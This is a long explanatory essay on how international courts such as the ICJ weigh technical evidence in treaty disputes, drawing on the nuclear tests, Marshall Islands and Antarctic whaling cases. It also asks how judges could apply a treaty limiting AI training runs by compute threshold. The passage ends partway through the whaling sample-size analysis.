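# International courts judging treaty compliance on technical evidence, and whether they could judge AI training

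## How a treaty dispute reaches an international court, and how facts are put before it

International courts settle legal disputes between states, many of them about whether a state has broken a treaty. Sometimes the treaty's meaning is fairly clear but the facts are hard to establish, because they involve hydrology, marine biology, chemistry or engineering. Judges trained as lawyers then have to decide what happened, or what is likely to happen, on evidence that specialists themselves dispute. States have brought such cases over dams, pulp mills, whaling and food safety. Several groups of researchers have proposed treaties to limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Judges applying such a treaty would face the same difficulty, with no earlier cases in the field to guide them.

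Suppose that a treaty bans the release of a certain industrial gas but makes an exception for gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. State A releases 400 tonnes in a year and says that its hospitals needed all of it. State B replies that a hospital system of that size could have used at most 50 tonnes, and that the rest went to factories for cleaning electronic parts. Both states accept the treaty and its exception, but they disagree about how much gas a steriliser consumes, how much leaks away, and what the factories' purchasing records mean. This example is invented, but the International Court of Justice decided a similar dispute in 2014, in which Australia challenged Japan's claim that its Antarctic whaling was scientific research. Before any court can consider the technical evidence, B has to find one with jurisdiction over A.

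### The courts

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), in The Hague, is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations and began work in 1946. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect its fifteen judges, no two of the same nationality, to nine-year terms. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the treaty that governs the Court's work, a judge needs either the qualifications for the highest judicial office in their own country or recognised competence in international law. The Statute does not require scientific training. The Court may take up any question of international law, and according to its *Handbook* (2019) it is the only court with both general and universal jurisdiction. Bonini (2026) found in *The International Court of Justice* that 156 of the 193 UN members had been involved in its cases.

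Only states can be parties there. If a private company released the gas in the example, B could not sue the company and would have to argue that A had failed to meet its own duties under the treaty.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, has 21 members and covers a narrower field. It hears disputes about the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the 1982 treaty on the use of the oceans, and about other agreements that give it jurisdiction. The tribunal's *States Parties* lists 172 parties to the Convention. Its Seabed Disputes Chamber can also hear companies and individuals in disputes over deep-sea mining.

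An arbitral tribunal is a panel that states set up for a single dispute, and they usually help choose its members. States often use these tribunals for disputes under the law of the sea. According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Jurisdiction*, a state may declare in advance that it prefers ITLOS, the ICJ, an ordinary arbitral tribunal, or a special one for technical subjects such as fisheries and marine pollution. If two states have not chosen the same forum, the dispute goes to ordinary arbitration unless they agree otherwise.

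At the World Trade Organization, a panel, normally of three people, hears complaints that a member's trade measure breaks the organisation's agreements. Scientific questions come up often, for instance when a government bans an imported food on health grounds. Members accept the system when they join, so a complainant doesn't need the other side's further consent. A panel's report takes effect once the members adopt it, which they do unless all of them, including the winner, object. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law, lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. A losing member could then stall a case by appealing, because the body could not hear the appeal.

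### Consent

Jurisdiction is a court's legal power to decide a case, and in disputes between states it depends on their consent. All 193 UN members are parties to the ICJ's Statute, but that alone does not oblige any of them to answer a claim. A state can consent in three main ways.

Treaty disputes most commonly reach an international court through a clause in the treaty itself. More than 300 treaties contain such a clause, according to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Bonini's sample clause, Article 22 of the convention against racial discrimination, lets any party to a dispute about the convention refer it to the ICJ if negotiation and the convention's own procedures have not settled it. A respondent can argue that such conditions have not been met before the court considers the merits. The Gambia relied on a clause in the Genocide Convention when it sued Myanmar in 2019 over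 the treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Court held in 2022 that The Gambia could sue although it had suffered no injury itself, because every party to that convention has an interest in seeing the others keep it.

A state may also declare that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general, towards any other state that has done the same. After Iceland made such a declaration in February 2026, 75 states had done so, according to Karsu's *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (2026). States attach conditions to their declarations. Iceland's applies only on condition of reciprocity, can be withdrawn by notice, and leaves law of the sea disputes subject to the limits in the law of the sea treaties, according to the text in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Canada narrowed its declaration in 2023. The United States accepted compulsory jurisdiction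 in 1946 and withdrew in 1985, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025). China has no declaration in force either.

Two states can instead sign a special agreement after a dispute has arisen and put an exact question to the judges. Burkina Faso and Niger asked the Court to draw their border between two points whose latitude and longitude they gave to the second of arc. This is attractive in a technical dispute because the parties can settle beforehand what the judges are to measure. But both states must sign, and a government that expects to lose has little reason to do so.

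B would therefore look for a clause in the gas treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction, and failing that, for declarations by both states accepting it. If it found neither, it could still file its application, but the Court would forward the papers to A and do nothing more until A consented. If A objects that the Court lacks jurisdiction, the judges decide whether they have it. Under the Rules of the International Court of Justice, A must ordinarily object within three months of B's first full pleading, and the objection suspends the argument about the gas.

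Everything so far concerns contentious cases, which are disputes between states that end in a judgment binding on them. The ICJ can also give an advisory opinion, a non-binding answer to a legal question from an authorised body. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask any legal question, while other authorised UN organs and agencies may ask only about matters within their own work. No state is a defendant, so no state's consent is necessary, and governments and international organisations may submit written statements. Ninety-one states and entities did so for the climate change opinion that the Court delivered in July 2025, the most in any advisory proceeding. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ what "sterilisation" covers in the gas treaty, but an advisory opinion would be poorly suited to finding out where A's 400 tonnes went.

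### Putting facts before the judges

A contentious case begins with written pleadings. The applicant files a Memorial setting out its facts, its legal argument and what it wants the Court to declare. The respondent answers in a Counter-Memorial, where it must admit or deny the applicant's facts. The judges may allow a second exchange. Each side annexes its documents, which in a technical case include data, models and reports by scientists it has hired. Once the written phase closes, a party can add a new document only if the other side agrees or the Court finds the document necessary, so new measurements may come too late.

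At the hearings that follow, each side may call witnesses, who tell the Court what they know of the facts, and experts, who explain and interpret. Experts called by one side are known as party-appointed experts. Each side must list its witnesses and experts beforehand and indicate what each will speak about. Both promise to tell the truth, and experts also promise that their statement will accord with their "sincere belief". The parties' lawyers question them, and the judges may too.

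Live testimony is nevertheless exceptionally rare at the ICJ, according to Legal Action Worldwide's *A Historic Milestone for Justice*. The judges learn most of what they know about a case from written documents. The hearings in the Myanmar case ran from 12 to 29 January 2026. The judges heard four witnesses and one expert in that time, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a page kept by IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar.

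The judges do not have to rely on what the parties choose to bring. They have several powers of their own:

- They may call on a party to produce a document or give an explanation. If the party refuses, the Court takes formal note of the refusal, but the Statute provides no penalty.
- They may ask an international organisation for information. For the gas treaty, a UN environmental or health agency would be an obvious choice.
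- They may gather evidence on the spot. In 1997 the judges toured the works on the Danube that Hungary and Slovakia were disputing.
- Under Article 50 of the Statute they may entrust "any individual, body, bureau, commission, or other organization" with an enquiry or an expert opinion.

Article 50 is the most important of these for technical disputes because it lets the Court appoint its own experts, who answer to neither side. After hearing the parties, the Court issues an order that defines the question, the number of experts and how to appoint them. The experts' report goes to both parties, who may comment on it, and where appropriate the Court pays the experts from its own funds. In the gas case, the judges could ask two hospital engineers how much gas A's sterilisers would use in a year. They may do this at any stage but are never required to. The Statute also allows assessors to sit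 with the judges without a vote.

If A, the respondent, does not appear, B may still ask for judgment in its favour, but the Court must first satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is "well founded in fact and law". The judgment cannot be appealed. The loser can seek revision only if a decisive fact is discovered that neither it nor the Court knew at the time of the judgment, and only if its ignorance was not due to negligence. It must apply within six months of the discovery and within ten years of the judgment.

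All this takes time, and A may keep releasing gas throughout. Provisional measures are binding interim orders that protect the parties' rights until the final judgment. A party can request them at any point in the case, the request takes priority over all other cases, and the judges may order measures different from those requested. The Statute refers only to measures that "ought to be taken", and the Court did not settle that such orders are binding until 2001. *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2026) reports that the judges unanimously ordered measures against Myanmar in January 2020, two months after The Gambia filed its case. Judgment came on 19 November 2026. ITLOS has somewhat wider power, since it may also act to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, and it can issue urgent orders while the states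 are still setting up an arbitral tribunal.

### Burden of proof, standard of proof and standard of review

Three rules govern what judges do with the evidence once they have it, and the gas example shows how each can change the result.

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a fact, and it normally falls on the state that asserts the fact. Suppose that a fire has destroyed A's hospital records and nobody can show where 350 of the 400 tonnes went. On that evidence, B loses if it has to prove that the gas went to factories, and A loses if it has to prove that its releases fell within the exception. Each state has a respectable argument for putting the burden on the other. A can argue that B alleges the breach, while B can argue that A is invoking an exception and had the records.

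The standard of proof is how convinced the judges must be before they treat a fact as established. Suppose B carries the burden, and after hearing everyone the judges think it about 70% likely that factories used some of the gas. B wins if it need only show that its account is more likely than not, but loses if the judges require near certainty. (The 70% is only illustrative, since the ICJ does not put percentages on its standards.) For a charge as grave as genocide, the Court demands evidence that is "fully conclusive", and Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argues that this standard makes such findings rare by design. AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026) reported that the November judgment was the first in which the Court condemned a state for that crime. That judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (International Court of Justice,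 2026), covers burden and standard under separate headings, in one paragraph each, and then devotes 49 paragraphs to how much weight the various kinds of evidence deserve.

The standard of review is how far judges re-examine a decision that a treaty leaves to the state. Suppose the records survive and show that all 400 tonnes did go to hospitals, but the treaty exempts only the amount "necessary" for sterilisation and leaves each government to set that amount by permit. A's health ministry set it at 400. The judges themselves think, from the engineering evidence, that 120 would have been enough, while reputable manuals give figures from 50 to 420. If the judges decide the matter afresh, A has exceeded the exception by 280 tonnes. If they ask only whether a reasonable government could have arrived at 400, A has kept to the treaty. Nobody disputes where the gas went, so neither the burden nor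 the standard of proof would help B.

### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run is a computation that adjusts those parameters to make the model perform better. In the basic case, the computer takes a passage of text, has the model predict the next fragment of a word, compares the prediction with the real fragment, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments.

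The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, short for floating-point operations: the number of additions, multiplications and similar steps that the computer carries out on numbers in the format it uses for decimals. For the most common type of model a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of text fragments)

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments of text takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is the total number of operations, not the number per second. If each of 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about 18 days. With 1,000 such chips, it would take about half a year and use the same number of FLOP.

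A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most proposals for international agreements rely on one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for the developer but no ban. Scholefield and colleagues noted that many of the international initiatives that existed in early 2025 relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles, which give a court little to enforce. Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for their treaty did not yet exist.

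The plan centres on the United States and China. Neither accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, so the Court could hear a dispute between them over a training run only if the treaty contained a clause referring such disputes to it, or if both governments agreed to go to the Court after the dispute arose.

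## Whether courts will hear disputes about weapons and national security

Even when a clause gives the Court jurisdiction, the judges may not reach the facts. They also ask whether the two states have a dispute and whether it is justiciable, meaning that a court can properly decide it by applying law. A claim under the gas treaty could fail on either ground. If B files its case without ever having complained to A, A can answer that the two have not yet disagreed about anything. If B complains that A's use of the gas is unwise, though the treaty allows it, B is asking for a policy change that no legal rule requires.

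Governments press these objections hardest in disputes about weapons. The ICJ has faced them in nuclear cases since 1973.

### The French tests in the Pacific

France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972, mostly at Mururoa atoll, about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia and New Zealand each sued France on 9 May 1973. Australia argued, among other things, that radioactive fallout on its soil violated its sovereignty. France replied by letter that the Court manifestly lacked jurisdiction, and took no further part in the proceedings.

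In the letter, France relied on a security reservation. When it accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1966, it excluded "disputes concerning activities connected with national defence". *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (International Court of Justice, 1973), the order on provisional measures, records Australia's answer. Australia argued that if judges could apply those words objectively, it was questionable whether developing nuclear weapons counted as national defence. It also argued that if France alone could decide what the words covered, the reservation was invalid and France's acceptance stood without it. Australia invoked a second basis for jurisdiction, the General Act of 1928, a treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes that both countries had joined. France's accession to the Act contained no defence exception, but France maintained that the Act had lapsed with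 the end of the League of Nations.

The judges left these arguments for later, because provisional measures require only that jurisdiction appear possible at first sight. They did not examine the science closely either. Australia alleged that the tests had left measurable radioactive material in food and in people. France pointed to the reports of Australia's own radiation advisory committee, which had concluded every year from 1967 to 1972 that the fallout did not endanger Australians' health. The Court said only that the information before it did not rule out that Australia might later prove irreparable damage. By eight votes to six, it told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. New Zealand got a matching order by the same vote. France nevertheless held another series of atmospheric tests that summer and a further series in 1974.

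The Court ended the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (International Court of Justice, 1974) in December 1974 without deciding whether it had jurisdiction or whether the tests were lawful. Australia had asked the judges to declare further atmospheric tests unlawful and to order France to stop. The majority first read that request together with the diplomatic notes and Australian ministers' speeches, and concluded that Australia's aim was to stop the tests and that the declaration was only a means to that end.

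The Court then considered the statements France had made outside court. In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests. In July the president told a press conference that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. The Court held that a state can bind itself by a public statement, spoken or written, if it intends to be bound, even if other states neither accept the statement nor offer anything in return. The legal force of such a promise rests on good faith, as a treaty's does, because other governments are entitled to rely on it.

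The Court reasoned that France now had a legal duty to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests, so Australia had what it wanted and the dispute had disappeared. It found by nine votes to six that the claim "no longer has any object". It expressly declined to address how much fallout had reached Australia or whether it was dangerous.

Australia had not regarded the French statements as a promise. Its attorney-general told the Senate in September 1974 that the latest one fell far short of an undertaking. But the Court never asked either party to argue the point, which was one of the complaints in *Joint Dissenting Opinion* (Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues, 1974). The four judges who signed it had several others:

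- Australia had described the declaration of illegality as its main request, so the majority had rewritten the claim.
- France had carried out 12 tests after Australia sued. A promise about 1975 did nothing to settle whether those were lawful, and Australia might later have sought compensation for them.
- France still maintained that its tests broke no rule, so the legal disagreement was as alive as before.
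- The majority had declared France to be under a binding obligation without first establishing that it had jurisdiction over France.

They added that Australia could not sue again, because France had by then withdrawn from the instruments on which the case rested. The dissent seems more convincing on what Australia had asked for, since the application expressly seeks a declaration. The majority's best point is that Australia had repeatedly asked France for an assurance, and a legally binding assurance gave it, in practice, much of what a judgment could have given.

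The majority did allow the applicant to ask the Court to examine the situation again if the "basis" of the judgment were affected. New Zealand, whose judgment contained the same passage, tried this in August 1995, after France announced eight underground tests in the South Pacific. *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (International Court of Justice, 1995) sets out New Zealand's argument that its original complaint had concerned contamination from nuclear testing of any kind. In 1974 the Court had treated a promise to stop atmospheric tests as enough. New Zealand said the Court would not have done so if it had known that underground tests could also contaminate the sea. New Zealand offered scientific evidence that some radioactive material had already escaped, and asked for an environmental impact assessment before any further explosion. France answered that the 1974 case had been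 only about atmospheric tests.

The International Court of Justice agreed with France and dismissed the request without examining the evidence about the atolls. The Independent reported that the vote was 12 to 3 and quoted New Zealand's prime minister calling it a decision on "purely technical grounds", by which he meant legal technicalities. France had held the first test on 5 September, 17 days before the ruling. It carried out six of the planned eight tests and ended the programme in January 1996.

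### The 1996 advisory opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Because this was a request for an advisory opinion, the nuclear powers could not rely on reservations. Several states still urged the judges to decline, arguing that the question was political and too abstract, and that answering it would likely disturb disarmament talks.

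In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice decided by 13 votes to 1 to give the advisory opinion requested. It held that a question's political aspects do not stop it from being a legal one. The judges had to identify the rules, interpret them and apply them to the use of nuclear weapons, which is ordinary judicial work. The motives behind the request and its political consequences were irrelevant. The Court also repeated its earlier remark that an opinion on the law may be especially necessary where political considerations are prominent.

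The judges found that using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, whose rules include a ban on attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. But according to *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (International Court of Justice, 1996), the Court could not "conclude definitively" whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. It cited the current state of the law and the "elements of fact at its disposal".

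The fourteen judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, which passed on the president's casting vote. Of the seven who voted against it, three thought that nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances, while others thought that their use could sometimes be lawful or that the Court should not have left the matter open. Mohamed Shahabuddeen, one of the three, argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* that if the use of nuclear weapons could be lawful at all, the nature of the weapon would confine it to extreme self-defence. He reasoned that the Court had therefore left undecided the only situation in which lawful use was seriously arguable.

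The Court's doubt was partly factual, and that part matters for technical disputes. Some governments had argued that a low-yield weapon could hit a military target without harming civilians. Whether that is true depends on the weapon's yield, the fallout, the target's surroundings and the risk of escalation. The Court had said at the outset that it did not need to study types of weapon or weigh complex scientific and strategic information. It later found that these governments had not specified when such use would be justified or shown that it would not escalate, so it lacked a sufficient basis to judge their claim. The Court could stop there because it was giving an opinion in general terms, but to judge a particular explosion it would have to examine the technical facts.

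The judges held unanimously that states have a duty to negotiate on nuclear disarmament in good faith and to bring the negotiations to a conclusion, not just to attend talks. The General Assembly had not asked about this. The finding drew on Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the 1968 agreement under which five nuclear powers kept their weapons and the other parties agreed not to acquire any.

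### The Marshall Islands cases

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, tried to enforce that duty. On 24 April 2014 it filed applications against nine nuclear-armed states, according to the law firm note *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* (Fietta). Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The cases against the other six went no further because those states did not consent.

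In October 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three Marshall Islands cases because it found no dispute between the parties. Under the Court's settled definition, a dispute exists when two states hold clearly opposite views on whether an international obligation has been performed. The judgment in the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (International Court of Justice, 2016), added that the evidence must show that, when the applicant filed, the respondent knew or could not have failed to know that the applicant positively opposed its views.

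The Marshall Islands relied mainly on a speech it had given ten weeks before filing, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. It had said there that states with nuclear arsenals were failing in their legal duty to negotiate. The Court considered the speech too general because it named no country and did not specify anything the United Kingdom had done wrong. The United Kingdom also had not attended the conference. The Marshall Islands could not use the lawsuit itself to prove the disagreement, because a respondent would then have no chance to answer the complaint before being taken to court.

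The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. The vote was nine to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan because the Court's vice-president, Abdulqawi Yusuf, joined the majority in those two but dissented in the British one. In his 2016 dissent, he criticised his colleagues for treating the three cases as almost identical. There was some reason to separate them, since India and Pakistan had supported General Assembly resolutions calling for disarmament negotiations, which the United Kingdom had opposed.

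Several judges thought the awareness test was new. James Crawford noted in a 2016 dissent that neither the Court nor its predecessor had ever rejected a case outright because no dispute existed on the day of filing. He favoured a flexible approach that allowed later conduct to serve as evidence of a dispute. *Separate opinion of Judge Sebutinde* calls the requirement "formalistic and alien to the Court's jurisprudence". Judge Bhandari agreed that there was no dispute, but he wanted less weight on what the respondent knew and would also have ruled on the other objections (*Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari*). One of these was the *Monetary Gold* principle, which prevents the Court from deciding a case if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that is not before it. The principle is an obvious difficulty when the complaint is that several countries have failed to negotiate with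 one another.

In theory, the Marshall Islands could have sent the United Kingdom a formal protest and brought the case again. But in February 2017 the United Kingdom changed its acceptance of jurisdiction to exclude disputes connected with nuclear weapons or nuclear disarmament, unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the 1968 treaty also consent and take part. This reservation is much harder to argue around than France's phrase about national defence because it explicitly names nuclear weapons.

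### Are security disputes unfit for courts?

France had a broader objection in 1973, which it made in a government white paper. The Court, it said, was being drawn into a "purely political and military" problem. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The dispute concerns weapons on which a state's survival may depend.
2. Governments make decisions about such weapons on political and military grounds.
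3. A court can decide a dispute only by applying legal rules.
4. A court therefore cannot decide this one.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, although nobody contests the third and the first two describe nuclear policy fairly. A government may have political reasons for an act that a legal rule forbids, so the argument also needs the premise that no legal rule governs the matter. Whether such a rule exists is itself a legal question. Onyeama and colleagues made this point in 1974. They wrote that France's objection, however phrased, amounted to saying that its tests broke no rule of international law, and that a court could settle that only by hearing the case. They would have dismissed a claim at the start if it had no reasonably arguable basis in law, or if it asked the judges to satisfy a political interest by changing the law.

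They were in the minority then, but the Court's reply in the 1996 opinion uses the same reasoning. The Court also applied that reasoning to an actual armed conflict between states in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Under a treaty that limits a weapon or a technology, the missing premise is false because the parties have written the rule themselves.

Showing that a question is legal does not answer another version of the objection, which is that judges cannot find the facts needed to apply the law. The relevant facts may be secret, the respondent may refuse to hand them over, and the judges may not understand them well enough to notice what is missing. The nuclear cases offer little evidence either way, because the Court never had to resolve a contested scientific fact in any of them. In 1973 a mere possibility of damage was enough. France's promise made the fallout data irrelevant in 1974,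 and the wording of the 1974 judgment made the data on the atolls irrelevant in 1995. The 1996 opinion dealt only with general rules, and the 2016 cases ended before the merits.

Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, read this record as reluctance to deal with nuclear weapons and accused the Court of bowing to the states that have them. The close votes and the novelty of the awareness test partly support that reading. But courts ordinarily settle preliminary objections before they look at evidence, and these applicants had unusually weak legal grounds. Australia and New Zealand were suing over a customary rule whose existence was disputed, and the Marshall Islands over a duty to negotiate that each state owed jointly with others. None of the three could rely on a treaty that set a technical limit and sent disputes about it to the Court.

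### What a treaty clause could fix

A treaty on training runs could remove several of these obstacles in advance. A disputes clause in the treaty would give the Court jurisdiction regardless of the parties' general declarations. The 1974 dissenters and the practice of the United States both support this. In 1946 the United States reserved the right to decide which disputes fell within its domestic jurisdiction. Onyeama and colleagues recorded that the State Department consistently advised that this reservation did not apply to a treaty's own disputes clause unless the treaty provided for it. The drafters would also have to forbid reservations to the clause, or a party could restore the national defence exception when it joined.

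A treaty can also place a security exception among its substantive rules, where small differences in wording greatly affect how much judges can review. If the treaty excuses conduct "necessary" for a state's security, judges can examine whether the conduct was necessary, but if it excuses whatever a party "considers necessary", they can examine far less. They may still be able to review whether the exception's other conditions were met. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, held that it could check for itself whether the emergency the exception required existed.

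The treaty could make the awareness test easy to satisfy. It could provide that a dispute exists if one party sends another a written notice identifying the suspected training run and the rule it may have broken, and the reply is unsatisfactory or has not arrived after, say, 30 days. It could also keep the clause in force for conduct before a party withdrew, so that a state could not escape a claim by leaving once the accusation became public.

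Treaty drafters would find it harder to avoid the result of the 1974 ruling. Suppose a government accused of a forbidden run announces that it has stopped and will not resume. If the applicant has asked only for an end to the run, the Court could treat that announcement as binding and close the case without finding out what the chips had been computing. The parties cannot instruct it to continue, because the Court holds that it can act as a court only while a dispute exists. The applicant can protect itself by also claiming compensation or a remedy for the past breach, which Australia had not done. The clause also would not bind a state outside the treaty, so the *Monetary Gold* principle could block a claim that required the Court to judge such a state's conduct first, for instance if that state hosted the data centre. The treaty could require parties to produce their computing records,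 but a government could still refuse in order to keep them secret, and the judges would then have to decide what they could infer from the refusal.

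## How closely judges review a claim that an activity is scientific research

The judges went deeper into the science in Australia's case against Japan over Antarctic whaling than in any of the nuclear cases. Japan accepted that the whaling treaty let it issue special permits only for scientific purposes, and said it was complying. Australia replied that the research was a cover for commercial whaling. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (International Court of Justice, 31 March 2014), the Court examined Japan's research plan in detail, including the statistical basis for the number of whales Japan intended to kill.

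Australia had filed the case in May 2010, relying on both states' general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Japan objected, citing a reservation about disputed maritime zones in Australia's declaration. The judges unanimously rejected the objection because Japan claimed no waters in the area. New Zealand, another party to the whaling treaty, intervened on how the Court should interpret it.

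### The ban and the exception

The treaty is the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling. Its member governments sit on the International Whaling Commission, which can change the catch limits by a three-quarters majority. A change does not bind a member that objects to it. In 1982 the Commission voted to reduce the limits for commercial whaling to zero. Japan objected, then withdrew its objection in 1986, and the ban took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season.

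Article VIII of the treaty lets a government give its nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on number and other conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the ban. The permit holder must process the carcasses as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds, so selling the meat is lawful. The treaty does not define scientific research.

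Japan began a research programme called JARPA in the first season after the ban took effect for Japan. Over 18 years its crews killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales. The case concerned a successor programme, JARPA II, which began in November 2005. JARPA II aimed to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition among whale species, trace changes in the structure of whale stocks, and improve the management of minke whales. The plan set annual targets of 850 minke whales (give or take 10%), 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

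The actual catches were much lower. The judgment gives the number of minke whales for five of the first eight seasons:

| Season | Minke whales killed | Share of the 850 target |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 853 | 100% |
| 2006–07 | 505 | 59% |
| 2007–08 | 551 | 65% |
| 2010–11 | 170 | 20% |
| 2012–13 | 103 | 12% |

The total by then was about 3,600, or around 450 a season, which leaves roughly 1,400 for the other three seasons. The crews killed 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons, ten of them in the first, and no humpbacks.

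### The test

Japan argued at first that the judges could check only whether its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Australia wanted them to look at objective features of the programme, such as its design and results. Near the end of the hearings, Japan moved closer to Australia's position and accepted that a state's decision must be "objectively reasonable".

The Court settled on a two-part test, and a programme has to pass both parts. The Court first asked whether the programme involved scientific research. If it did, the Court asked whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research, which depended on whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

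The judges would not assess whether Japan's objectives were important or whether it had found the best way to pursue them. But they held that whether whaling is for science cannot depend simply on what the government granting the permit believes, and they expected that government to explain the objective basis for its decision. In the gas example, a court using this approach would ask A's health ministry to show how it got from the hospitals' needs to 400 tonnes, rather than work out its own figure for those needs.

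JARPA II easily passed the first part of the test. Scientific staff collected and analysed data systematically, and the objectives fell within categories that the Commission's guidelines recognised. The Court therefore accepted that the programme could "broadly be characterized" as scientific research. The rest of the case was mostly about the programme's scale.

### The experts

Australia called two scientists: Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Nick Gales, chief scientist of the Australian Antarctic Program. Japan called Lars Walløe, an emeritus professor at the University of Oslo who advised the Norwegian government on marine mammals. All three submitted written statements in April 2013, and each side could respond in writing to the other side's statements. At the hearings that summer, Japan's counsel Vaughan Lowe cross-examined Mangel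 and Gales, and Australia's solicitor-general, Justin Gleeson, cross-examined Walløe. Several judges also questioned all three.

In *Whales, science, and scientific whaling in the International Court of Justice*, Mangel (2016) wrote that Australia asked him to draw up criteria for a genuine research programme and to assess JARPA II against them. He said that, to protect his independence, Australia did not tell him its legal strategy, which he learned only as the hearings went on.

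Walløe defended much of the programme. He testified that it had already produced valuable information and that the minke target seemed to be of the right size by his own calculations, which the Court never received. He also made several concessions:

- Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they set their sample sizes.
- Funding seemed to have influenced those sizes, though he saw nothing wrong with that.
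- The six-year period behind the minke figures was "arbitrary".
- The fin whale proposal was "not very well conceived".
- The programme could have cooperated better with other Japanese research institutes.

These concessions were especially useful because the judges had less need to choose between rival scientists. For example, the Court could point out that the experts on both sides agreed about the lack of transparency. It did not hear directly from any of the Japanese scientists who designed JARPA II.

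### How Japan arrived at 850 whales

Australia did not argue that research may never involve killing whales. Both sides agreed that nobody can examine a whale's organs or stomach contents without killing it. Their experts disagreed about how reliable and valuable the resulting data were, but the judges treated this as a matter of scientific opinion and did not try to settle it. They found that killing whales for research was not unreasonable in itself.

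Japan had also told the Court that it killed no more whales than it considered necessary. It accepted a duty to give due regard to the Commission's recommendations, some of which asked governments to consider other methods. A judge therefore asked what study Japan had made of non-lethal methods before it fixed its sample sizes. Japan cited two documents. One was a single page from 1997, on which the Commission's Scientific Committee had summarised a disagreement among its members. The other was an unpublished paper on the original JARPA from 2007, two years after JARPA II began. It called methods that recover their cost "more desirable" because whale research is costly. The Court found no evidence that Japan had ever examined whether biopsies, satellite tags and sighting surveys could replace part of the catch.

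The judges then reconstructed how Japan had set its targets. The researchers chose what to measure, such as the proportion of mature females that are pregnant, and how. They calculated how many whales each measurement would require under various assumptions, picked a figure or range for each measurement, and settled on a total. Australia objected to how they had chosen among the results but did not challenge the equation they used.

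The pregnancy rate shows how much those choices matter. If 90% of mature females are pregnant at the start, Japan's plan gave these annual sample sizes for detecting a decline:

| Rate of decline | Whales a year, six-year study | Whales a year, twelve-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

A slow decline is hard to distinguish from chance differences between one year's sample and the next. The figures roughly follow the usual formula for fitting a straight trend line, in which the annual sample *n* depends on the rate of change *r* and the length of the study *T*:

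n ∝ 1 / (r² × T³)

Doubling the length of the study therefore cuts the annual sample to about an eighth, and doubling the rate of decline cuts it to about a quarter. Japan's researchers chose to look for a decline of between 1% and 1.5% over six years, which requires between 663 and 1,617 whales a year. At the 1.5% rate, a six-year study would kill almost 4,000 whales in all, and a twelve-year study about 1,040.

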